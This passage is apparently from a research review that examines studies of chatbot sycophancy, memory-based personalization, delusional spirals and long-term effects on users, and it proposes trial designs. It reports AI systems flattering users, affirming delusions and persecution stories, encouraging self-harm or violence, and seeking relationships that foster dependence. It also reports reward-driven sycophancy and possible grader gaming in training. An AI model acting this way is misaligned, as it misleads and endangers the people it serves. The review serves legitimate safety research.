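To measure agreement, Jain and colleagues took ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They rewrote each one so that it might have come from any student, and ended it with a question like "Was I wrong?" They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o classified the answers, and its classifications matched the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300.

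Reddit's verdict is a debatable standard. In one scenario, the user keeps finding a friend's hair in the food she cooks and asks her to wear a hairnet, and a reasonable person could say the request was fine. Such disagreement makes the absolute rates hard to interpret but matters less for comparisons on the same ten scenarios.

Each model answered under four conditions: with no history, with the student's real conversation, with a memory profile summarizing that conversation, and with unrelated machine-written chats of the same length. The table gives the changes in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

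| Model | Sycophantic answers, no history | Change with unrelated chats | Change with real conversation | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9.2 | +11.7 | +45.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −0.6* | +2.1* | +32.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +5.3 | +4.5 | +16.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −8.8 | +4.9* | +2.8* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15.2 | +24.7 | −6.3* |

Jain and colleagues write the increases as percentages, such as "+45%" for Gemini, but they are percentage points. Gemini's rate rose from 30% to about 75%, so it was about 2.5 times as high. (Strictly, the 45 points are an estimate for students who were neither men nor liberals. For the other groups, the estimates run from 37 to 48.)

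Two models did not follow the pattern. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change with either kind of user information, although a second analysis that pooled all the conditions found a significant rise of 5.8 points with a memory profile. Llama 4 Scout became much more sycophantic with the real conversation but not with the profile. Its answers turned to gibberish with some long histories, so Jain and colleagues dropped 38% of the real conversations for that model.

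The memory profiles had the largest effect on the other three models, even though a profile contains less information than the conversation it summarizes. One possible reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer. The study had no wrong-user control, in which the model is given another student's profile, so the 45 points could come from the instruction, from the presence of any profile, or from what the profile said about that student.

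The unrelated chats provide a control for the real conversations. They raised Gemini's sycophancy almost as much as the real conversations did, and GPT-4.1 mini's slightly more. Most of the increase in those two models may therefore have little to do with personalization, though it is still a problem for anyone who has long conversations with them.

### Mirroring a student's politics

To measure perspective sycophancy, Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each student saw an answer written with their conversation as context and one written without it, in random order, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each answer reflected their own views.

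Having the conversation made no significant difference to the mirroring score overall, but its effect depended on whether the model could work out the student's politics. The researchers had each model guess the student's views, and the student rated the guess for accuracy. When the guess was very accurate, the conversation raised the mirroring score by about 0.4 points more for Claude and 0.25 more for GPT-4.1 mini than when the model had declined to guess. GPT-4.1 mini's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 71% of students, and Claude's for 45%.

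A student's rating of how well an answer reflects their views is also a measure of fit, so the increase that Jain and colleagues count as a warning sign of sycophancy would raise a model's score on a benchmark like PRISM. Whether an answer is sycophantic depends on what it leaves out. Choosing to explain voter identification to a conservative may be harmless, but never mentioning the objections to it would be more serious. The ratings don't distinguish between these cases, and the researchers did not examine whether such answers change anyone's political beliefs over time.

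Two weeks is also short, and the students were not in crisis. Jain and colleagues built the memory profiles themselves because companies don't make their memory systems available for this kind of test.

### The logs of 19 people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied much more extreme cases. They collected the chat histories of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. Some responded to a survey the researchers advertised, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed in this way. The researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion, were not in English or were hard to read.

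The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o where the model could be identified. In about half of them, the user developed a pseudoscientific theory, such as one about faster-than-light travel. One participant believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

Moore and colleagues defined 28 behaviors and had Gemini 3 Flash check every message for them. Its labels matched the human majority on 77.9% of a sample of 560. The model flagged 15.5% of user messages as showing delusional thinking. It flagged 21.2% of chatbot messages as implying that the chatbot was sentient, and 37.5% as describing the user or their ideas as hugely important.

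The paper puts the share of sycophantic chatbot messages at more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Both figures include messages that only restate what the user said to show understanding, which good therapists also do. Many of these messages would not be sycophantic by the definition used here.

Two researchers confirmed 69 messages in the logs in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9%. After messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper twice gives the rate at which it encouraged violence as 33.3%, but once as 17%, which may be a mix-up with the 16.7% rate for discouraging it.

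After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations lasted more than twice as long as they did after other messages at a similar point. Such messages might keep people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation might be more likely to send them. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the data fit both explanations.

One user effectively built a memory system by hand, asking the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasting that message into a series of new conversations and revising it along the way. The chatbot described the result as "emergent behavior". Several other participants used rituals or coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next. A benchmark that supplies a list of preferences would not include this kind of personalization, in which the stored text describes the assistant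 and the user keeps adjusting it to get the character they want.

These percentages don't measure how often chatbots cause such harm, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had been harmed and then kept the logs with delusions. Delusions were therefore certain to be common. The study also had no logs from similar people who came to no harm, so it is unclear which chatbot behaviors are specific to these cases. For example, chatbots may also tell thousands of unharmed users that their ideas are brilliant.

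### Who influences whom

A conversation could become delusional because the chatbot leads the user on, repeats what a deluded user says, or does both. Mehta and colleagues tried to separate these influences, using the same labeling method and logs from 19 people recruited in the same way. They reduced each message to a yes or no for whether it endorsed a delusion. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the users in 15.3% of theirs.

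The statistical model predicts each message from the delusional messages that came before it:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{other}}\, z_{\text{other}} + \beta_{\text{self}}\, z_{\text{self}}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that the next message endorses a delusion, and $\alpha$ is the speaker's starting level. Each $z$ is a running total that rises with every delusional message from either the other party or the speaker, then fades. Each $\beta$ is the strength of that total's influence. With two speakers, there are four pathways of influence. The half-life in the table is the number of turns the influenced party takes before a message loses half its influence.

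| Pathway | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message influences the chatbot strongly but briefly, with only about 22% of the influence left after one more turn. A single delusional message from the chatbot has a much weaker influence on its later replies, but about 76% of that influence is left after one more turn, so the influences add up if the next reply is delusional too. This is why the chatbot's influence on itself contributes most on average. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, that contribution was above 2, enough to raise the chance of a delusional reply from 7%, roughly the starting level, to 36%.

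When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, its predictions became significantly worse. They take this as evidence of a feedback loop but say it doesn't prove causation. The test shows only that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's next ones. For example, if a user hasn't slept for two nights, the lack of sleep might make both the user's and the chatbot's messages more delusional.

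The labeling could also create some of the pattern. The LLM that labeled each message was also given the three messages before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot might have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was. The chatbot may also seem consistent partly because the conversation stayed on the same topic. A memory file that mentioned the user's theory would have a similar effect, since it would be in the prompt for every reply.

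If the finding is right, tests should check whether a model abandons a mistake it has already made several times, as well as whether it agrees with the user's latest message. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a harmful reply, as OpenAI did with the fixed conversations in its GPT-5.1 tests. A stricter version would measure the effect of the chatbot's own words directly by running the same conversation twice, once with its earlier delusional replies and once with corrections in their place, and comparing what it writes next.

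The same influence could carry over between conversations if a memory system stores the assistant's delusional replies, much like the feedback loop that the PS-Bench researchers suspected. Saving only the user's statements, as Mem0 does, would help only partly, because users often repeat what the chatbot has told them.

### One and a half million conversations

Companies can study far more conversations than outside researchers can. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations with an automated tool that kept the raw text private. Anthropic, which makes Claude, did most of the research, and outsiders can't repeat it on the same data.

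They looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs or lead the user to hand moral judgments or personal decisions to the assistant. They call this disempowerment potential. The most common severe type, the potential for false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

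In some conversations, Claude affirmed elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Some of these users later came back and expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

The ratings are especially relevant to fit benchmarks. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. Users may enjoy being misled or may genuinely want to defer to an assistant, and Sharma and colleagues leave both possibilities open. People who rate conversations are also a small and unusual group. Even so, a developer that trained on these ratings could make such conversations more common.

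In the same feedback data, disempowerment potential seemed to increase between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model. The mix of people giving feedback may have changed, or users may have started trusting the assistant with more personal matters.

For privacy reasons, the study analyzed each conversation separately, so a user who became slightly more convinced of something in each of 50 chats might never appear in the severe category. The study also mostly measured the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what the person did next.

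### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had already run into trouble with user ratings. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on April 27 and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

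The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including some meant to make better use of user feedback and memory. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as a training reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the evidence pointed in different directions:

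- **Offline tests:** these use fixed sets of questions, on subjects such as math, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good.
- **A/B tests:** a small number of users tried the new model, and they seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers:** some said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem.

None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided that users' approval outweighed testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

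The A/B tests measured whether people liked the model, and showed that they did. Like a fit score, the test results could not go down when users were pleased for bad reasons.

OpenAI also says that memory makes the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase. It gives no figures. The later results from Jain and colleagues suggest that the effect can be large in some models and absent in others, but the researchers didn't test GPT-4o or ChatGPT's own memory.

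In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people come to regret flattering advice. But it would not help the woman who has become certain that lime juice makes raw pork safe, since she may still be satisfied months later. OpenAI also announced more personalization features, saying that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users.

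OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behavior could block a launch. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first results. On a fixed set of messages resembling real use, where a lower score means less sycophancy, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the slower reasoning model 0.040. In a random sample of replies from an early A/B test, sycophancy was less common with the standard model than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

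These reductions are relative, and OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. It had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5. If a similar grader scored the tests, some of the improvement could come from GPT-5 learning to score well with that grader. The sample of real replies is still clearly better than the April 2025 tests, because it can detect sycophancy that users enjoy. In October 2025, OpenAI added the tests for emotional reliance described earlier, after working with more than 170 mental health experts.

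### Memory on, memory off

A company with millions of logs might try to measure the effect of personalization by comparing users who have memory turned on with those who don't. Suppose 12% of replies are sycophantic for the first group and 8% for the second. Memory could cause the 4-point difference, but people who leave it on may use the assistant more often for personal problems, where sycophancy is more common with or without memory.

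The company could deal with this by taking real messages from users with memory enabled and generating each reply again without it. If the rate fell from 12% to 11%, memory would account for only 1 of the 4 percentage points. This would repeat the paired comparison that Jain and colleagues ran, but with the company's real memory system and the users' own questions.

Replayed messages still don't include the user's reaction, and logs don't cover the rest of the person's life. If someone stops writing about a conspiracy theory, the log can't show whether they gave it up, moved to another chatbot, or found friends who share it. To find out how memory affects people's beliefs, researchers would have to randomly assign some users a chatbot with memory and others one without, then repeatedly ask both groups what they think.

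## Studies that follow people for weeks or months

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial that randomly gave some people a chatbot with memory and others one without between April and June 2025. The trial mainly tested whether an AI that tries to befriend people makes them attached to it. But because it also varied memory, it is the most direct evidence here of what personalization does to people over several weeks.

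### Setting how friendly the model is

The chatbot was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to one layer's numbers to push the model's behavior in a chosen direction:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the layer's original numbers, $v$ is the vector, and $\lambda$ is how much of it to add. Kirk (who also led the work on PRISM) and her colleagues trained $v$ on pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply avoided a relationship and the other sought one, for instance by joking, simulating emotion or claiming to have lived through something similar. Adding the vector makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it makes relationship-avoiding replies more likely. Each participant talked to a model with $\lambda$ set to −1, −0.5,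 0, 0.5 or 1. According to scores from GPT-4.1, the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as Llama with $\lambda$ set to 0.28.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but a participant could undo them by asking the AI to talk like a close friend. When the researchers simulated such requests, the prompted models' scores for relationship-seeking dropped by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale. The steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points, though this test used slightly stronger settings than the trial did.

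The vector that changed friendliness also raised Llama's score on a sycophancy benchmark, from 36.9% at −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of friendliness from those of flattery.

The 2,028 participants were a representative sample of UK adults. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% finished. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation, and about 87% of them answered a follow-up survey roughly a month later.

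### Liking fades while attachment grows

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had fallen to 4 points. A developer who relied on ratings from first conversations would overestimate how much people will enjoy a friendly model a month later. Most preference datasets, including PRISM, consist of such early ratings.

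The relationship-seeking versions did, however, increase attachment. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over, and these versions raised the rating by 6 points on average. The gap widened over the month, even as people felt less understood by the AI. The effects were strongest at a setting of 0.5 and weaker at 1.

In a study by Kirk and colleagues, about 23% of participants became sadder about stopping their conversations with the model while enjoying them less. The researchers treat this as a sign of dependency and estimate that one additional case occurs for every 23 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Their main classification uses only the direction of each trend, so some of these cases may involve very small changes.

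In the emotional conversations, the researchers measured people's mood before and after each session. Mood improved by 2.53 points more with the friendlier, relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. But the benefit of the relationship-seeking versions shrank by 0.12 points per session. The benefit of the others shrank by 0.04 points per session, which was not significantly different from zero. At those rates, the gap would narrow by about 1.5 points over 20 sessions.

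The relationship-seeking versions had no lasting benefit for wellbeing. After four weeks, they had changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from −0.05 to 0.05, and had no significant effect on loneliness and social connection. People who had discussed emotional topics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who had discussed policy.

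### What memory changed

In the memory condition, GPT-4o summarized each conversation, including facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, and any advice the AI had given. Llama received these summaries in its prompt, with an instruction to use them. In the other condition, Llama started each day with no record of earlier conversations.

Memory made almost no difference to most outcomes. People whose AI had memory did not find it significantly more engaging, likeable or helpful, and their emotional and social health was about the same as the other group's. They did notice the memory, because they gave an average of 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether the AI seemed to remember earlier conversations, compared with 33.0 in the other group.

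People whose chatbot had memory did differ from the others on two measures. They saw the AI slightly more as a friend and less as a tool (by 3 points out of 100), and they saw AI assistants as more conscious (by 4.5 points). Kirk and colleagues suggest that a friendly manner can make a chatbot seem personalized even without memory. Among chatbots without memory, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 13.2 points more personalized than the relationship-avoiding ones.

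With about 1,000 people in each group, the trial would probably have detected a large average effect of memory on wellbeing. It is less informative about a small group of vulnerable users, because an average could hide their results. Talking for ten minutes a day on topics from a menu also gives a memory system much less material than using ChatGPT for work, health and relationships. These outcomes describe how people felt, so they don't conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that memory profiles can make some models much more sycophantic. An assistant could agree with a user's mistakes more often without changing the user's answers to a wellbeing questionnaire.

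The researchers did collect data on opinions. In the policy conversations, the AI argued for a proposal, and participants rated their support for it before and after. Participants also had weekly conversations about moral dilemmas. Kirk and colleagues leave the analysis of these influence tasks to a separate paper and don't report changes in support for policies in this one. The policy ratings would still be an imperfect test of belief reinforcement. Participants could pick from 25 topics, so a series of daily ratings may not follow one opinion, and the AI argued for the proposal whether or not the participant supported it.

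### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a study by MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to one of three kinds of conversation: personal, non-personal or anything the participant liked. None of the nine resulting conditions varied personalization, since "personal" conversations used prompts such as what the participant felt grateful for.

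Because participants were randomly assigned, people who were already lonely had the same chance as everyone else of getting each version, so later differences between these groups probably came from the chatbot. At the end, people who used the expressive voice were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than text users (a coefficient of −0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5), as were people who used the neutral voice (−0.07). People in personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics (0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) but less dependent (−0.06).

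These effects are small, and the analysis adjusted for how long people used the chatbot each day. This adjustment is questionable because the assigned condition affected how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, and users of the expressive voice averaged 6.16. The adjusted figures don't measure the total effect of giving someone a voice chatbot, and the adjustment could introduce bias. Fang and colleagues also first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any attachment that formed in the first few days.

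The best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, socialized less and became more dependent on it. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond a required minimum. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain the small average declines in loneliness and socializing over the month.

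### A year with Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including friends and romantic partners. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American Character.AI users, then surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. The survey covers a far longer period than either trial, but users, not the researchers, decided whether to use the app and how much, and they had already used it for more than a month.

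People who used the chatbots heavily at first tended to still use them heavily a year later, and heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower wellbeing. The link was weak, since scoring one standard deviation higher in use, companionship or self-disclosure at the first survey predicted a drop in wellbeing of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations through continued use.

Zhang and colleagues found that heavier chatbot users spent less time with other people, and that those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. They argue that chatbots displace human company. But they asked about time with people only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and wellbeing. The survey would show the same pattern if people turned to Character.AI because they had lost touch with friends.

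The survey also lost 63% of its participants. Of the 743 people lost, about 704 were no longer active on the recruitment website and could not be contacted. Heavier users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return.

Losses like these can create a false link between heavy use and poor wellbeing. Suppose a survey starts with 200 heavy users and 200 light users, and half of each group is doing well. Everyone returns for the next round except 80 of the 100 heavy users who are doing well, perhaps because they found better work and stopped filling in surveys for money. Of the 120 heavy users who remain, only 20 are doing well, or 17%, compared with 50% of the light users. Heavy use now looks harmful, although it had no connection with wellbeing in the full group. Losses can also hide a real harm if the heavy users who are doing worst are the ones who leave.

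Zhang and colleagues adjusted for wellbeing at the start and for each person's estimated chance of returning, which should remove some of the bias. They acknowledge that these adjustments can't correct for all of it, such as bias from unmeasured events in the lives of people who left. The trial by Kirk and colleagues is less exposed to this problem because it lost only 9% of its participants, at similar rates across conditions.

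Researchers can also follow people over long periods through what they have already written. For *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit posts from users of the companion app Replika, covering the year before and the year after each user's first post in a Replika forum. Compared with matched users of other forums, their language after that post contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching makes the groups more alike, but it can't rule out that a crisis led someone both to join the forum and to write more about feeling depressed. People may also have started using Replika long before their first post.

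Researchers who want more control have to use their own chatbot, and people might not treat it like the one they know. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed 110 people who already had AI companions as they talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their perceptions of it and of their own companions had begun to converge. This is somewhat reassuring about experiments with unfamiliar chatbots, but it also suggests that a single session may misrepresent how people will come to see a chatbot.

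### What a sycophantic answer does to people's judgment

None of the studies above randomly assigned sycophancy on its own, but some shorter experiments have. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people. They found that even one interaction with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

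One dilemma in the research came from someone who had hung trash on a tree in a park without trash cans. The top-voted Reddit reply said visitors should take their trash home. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues describes two of these designs. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an answer that either took their side or agreed with Reddit's verdict against them. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers made the chatbot either non-sycophantic or about as sycophantic as commercial models. The table shows how much sycophancy changed the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

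| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right the person felt | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

People also rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. A benchmark based on ratings would therefore have favored the AI that made people less willing to apologize. People may have been less willing to apologize because the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person, and that person's point of view, less often.

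The figures don't show how much of the difference comes from flattery, because Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they felt only after the answer or conversation, and had no comparison group without AI. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the comparison model in the scenario experiments as instructed to be critical. If someone would have given a rating of 4.5 without AI, the sycophantic model might have raised it to 5 and the critical one lowered it to 4. Flattery would then account for only half of the 1-point difference. In the second experiment, it is also unclear who was in the wrong, since the researchers heard only one side of each conflict.

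Measuring opinions beforehand helps with the first of these problems. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people, four language models and four political topics. Participants said how strongly they supported gun control, for example, and how certain they were, before the researchers randomly assigned them to a condition, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Rathje and colleagues conclude that because people prefer sycophantic AI and fail to recognize it, it could create echo chambers that make them more extreme and overconfident. The work had not been peer reviewed when PsyPost covered it in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

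This comes close to belief reinforcement as defined here, particularly where certainty increases. But a political attitude has no correct answer, so it is harder to say when more certainty is unwarranted. Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle is better for this because they knew the rule and could see people grow more confident in a wrong guess. Neither study shows whether the extra confidence lasted a week.

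The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* cites Glickman and Sharot (2025) as evidence that repeated feedback between people and AI systems can amplify biases in people's judgments. An experiment with a single conversation could therefore underestimate the effect of a month of conversations. It could also overestimate the effect if people get used to the flattery, as they did to the friendly chatbots in the British trial.

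### How the outcomes relate to the three harms

| Study | Duration | What the researchers assigned | Beliefs or opinions measured | Memory varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking, topic, memory | Policy support, before and after chats (changes not reported); views on AI consciousness, once | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Text or voice, type of conversation | Not among the four main outcomes | No |
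| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | Nothing | Not a main outcome | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | One session | Sycophantic or not | How right the person felt, once | No |
| Rathje and colleagues | Short experiments | Type of chatbot | Political attitudes and certainty, more than once | No |
| Batista and Griffiths | About 5 minutes | How the chatbot chose its examples | Confidence in a guess, before and after | No |

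The long studies mostly measured mood, attachment, loneliness and wellbeing. These are important, but they don't show whether an assistant reinforces people's beliefs. A person can become attached to an assistant that always corrects their mistakes, or become sure of something false without feeling any lonelier. Reliance is more closely connected to belief reinforcement. Kirk and colleagues measured it partly by asking people whether they had used the AI's information or acted on its advice. Reliance scores were 8.6 points higher for emotional conversations than for political ones. Acting on advice more often does more damage if the advice is bad, but the score doesn't measure the quality of the advice.

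The only measure of sycophancy in the steering-vector trial is its model's benchmark scores. Those tests varied the vector, and the paper reports no comparison of the model's sycophancy with and without memory. The short experiments assigned sycophancy directly, so they are better evidence of how it affects people than of whether personalization causes it.

None of these studies measured safety erosion. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm in every conversation, and participants used it only for technical problems. This is weak evidence of safety, because someone who welcomed a harmful answer would have had no reason to report it.

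Of the six studies in the table, only the one by Kirk and colleagues varied memory. It also collected opinions repeatedly, so their separate paper could show whether memory made the AI more persuasive. The results in the 2025 paper don't show this, and the other five studies can't, because they tracked beliefs only during a short experiment or not at all.

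## How long-term harm could be tested

A study connecting memory with changes in belief would have to vary the assistant's memory, test the assistant and question the user over several months. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) proposed principles for such tests. They call a test static if it scores isolated answers, and interactive if it follows how a conversation develops or how using a model changes people over time. A test that uses simulated conversations can therefore be interactive, and a study in which real people rate single answers is static.

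According to the proposal, static tests can miss a harmful pattern in answers that each look harmless, such as an assistant telling a user ten times in a month that her friends are at fault. They can also miss bad behavior that appears only after several turns.

### From principles to studies

The proposal recommends basing test scenarios on what people want from an assistant and how they use it, since someone who delegates a task behaves differently from someone who is just chatting. It also recommends that researchers identify which model behavior might change people, then measure both the behavior and the change. Finally, it recommends that they compare the strengths and weaknesses of chat logs, controlled studies and simulated users. Logs are realistic but rarely establish causes, controlled studies are expensive and somewhat artificial, and simulations may misrepresent people.

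Two studies from 2026 put much of this into practice, one for sycophancy and one for memory. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do real damage because the user was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. They also added a step that removed validating language from the neutral version's answers. This let them compare flattery with neutral answers instead of criticism, avoiding a problem in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

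People with the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They were also nearly as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask friends and family. They felt no more certain of their views than the neutral group, which is some evidence against belief reinforcement. However, the conversations were about personal dilemmas rather than checkable claims, and the chatbot kept no memory between conversations.

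*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, varied a chatbot's memory. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, a profile from a survey, or no personal information. People felt closer to the chatbot over the five days, at about the same rate in all three groups. Memory had no significant effect on most other outcomes, although people whose chatbot had it seemed to reveal more about themselves over time. The study was short, and it did not vary sycophancy or ask about factual beliefs.

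### A trial with three kinds of memory

Suppose a company recruits adults who already use its assistant and randomly assigns each of them to one of three versions for a year:

- Memory on: the assistant uses its ordinary memory.
- Memory off: every conversation starts without information about the user.
- Style and format only: the assistant remembers that a user likes short answers or bullet points, but nothing about the user's life or opinions.

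Comparing memory on with memory off measures the total effect of memory. If users become surer of false beliefs with full memory but not with the style version, the cause is probably the stored information about their lives and opinions.

The style version cannot be assumed to be harmless, however. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, such as where to run a generator when the user has an attached garage. He compared answers to each question with and without a stored note that the user prefers short, simple answers. With the note, the share of answers that left out a critical fact, such as the risk of carbon monoxide, rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. It also rose for the other three models. Between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Language models wrote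 the scenarios and graded the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the trial should still count omissions as well as false statements.

All three versions also need the same instructions. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, people in the memory group were less willing to take the chatbot's advice after the first session, even though it had no earlier conversations to remember. The researchers suspect this was because that group's chatbot had extra instructions on how to personalize. In the year-long trial, the memory-off version should therefore get the same instruction to use what it knows about the user, followed by an empty list.

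### Questions for a copy of the assistant

Every two weeks, software copies each user's assistant, including its current memory, and puts a set of questions to the copy, as in the test for safety erosion described earlier. *DynamicMem* uses quarterly checkpoints in a similar way to test recall. Here the questions would cover three areas:

- Factual: a message takes a false claim for granted and asks for advice, for example on serving raw pork with lime juice.
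- Moral: the user describes a conflict in which they behaved badly and asks whether they were wrong.
- Safety: the user asks for something harmful to anyone, or something dangerous only to a person with their medical history.

The software asks each question with the user's memory, with an empty memory, and, as a wrong-user control, with the memory of another user who has similar interests. All three versions use the same model on the same day, and the software repeats each question several times because answers vary by chance. Most questions stay the same all year so that the scores are comparable. A few are based on false beliefs the user reported at the start, since an assistant might correct a common myth but agree with a false belief about a subject the user brings up every week.

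An assistant with memory off has no information about its user, so its copies would all behave alike. The memory-off group is included to show what happens to the people who use this assistant.

### Questions for the user

On the same dates, participants rate how likely each claim in a set is to be true, from 0 to 100. Researchers can check all the claims, and half are false. Participants also judge a few moral conflicts, including one of their own.

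Batista and Griffiths showed that an assistant that supports everyone's views can make people more certain without changing the average rating, so the average could hide the harm. Researchers should therefore track how each user rates the false claims they already leaned towards. Some of those ratings will drop by chance, because people who give a high rating once often give a lower one the next time. This happens in every group, so researchers should compare the changes between groups.

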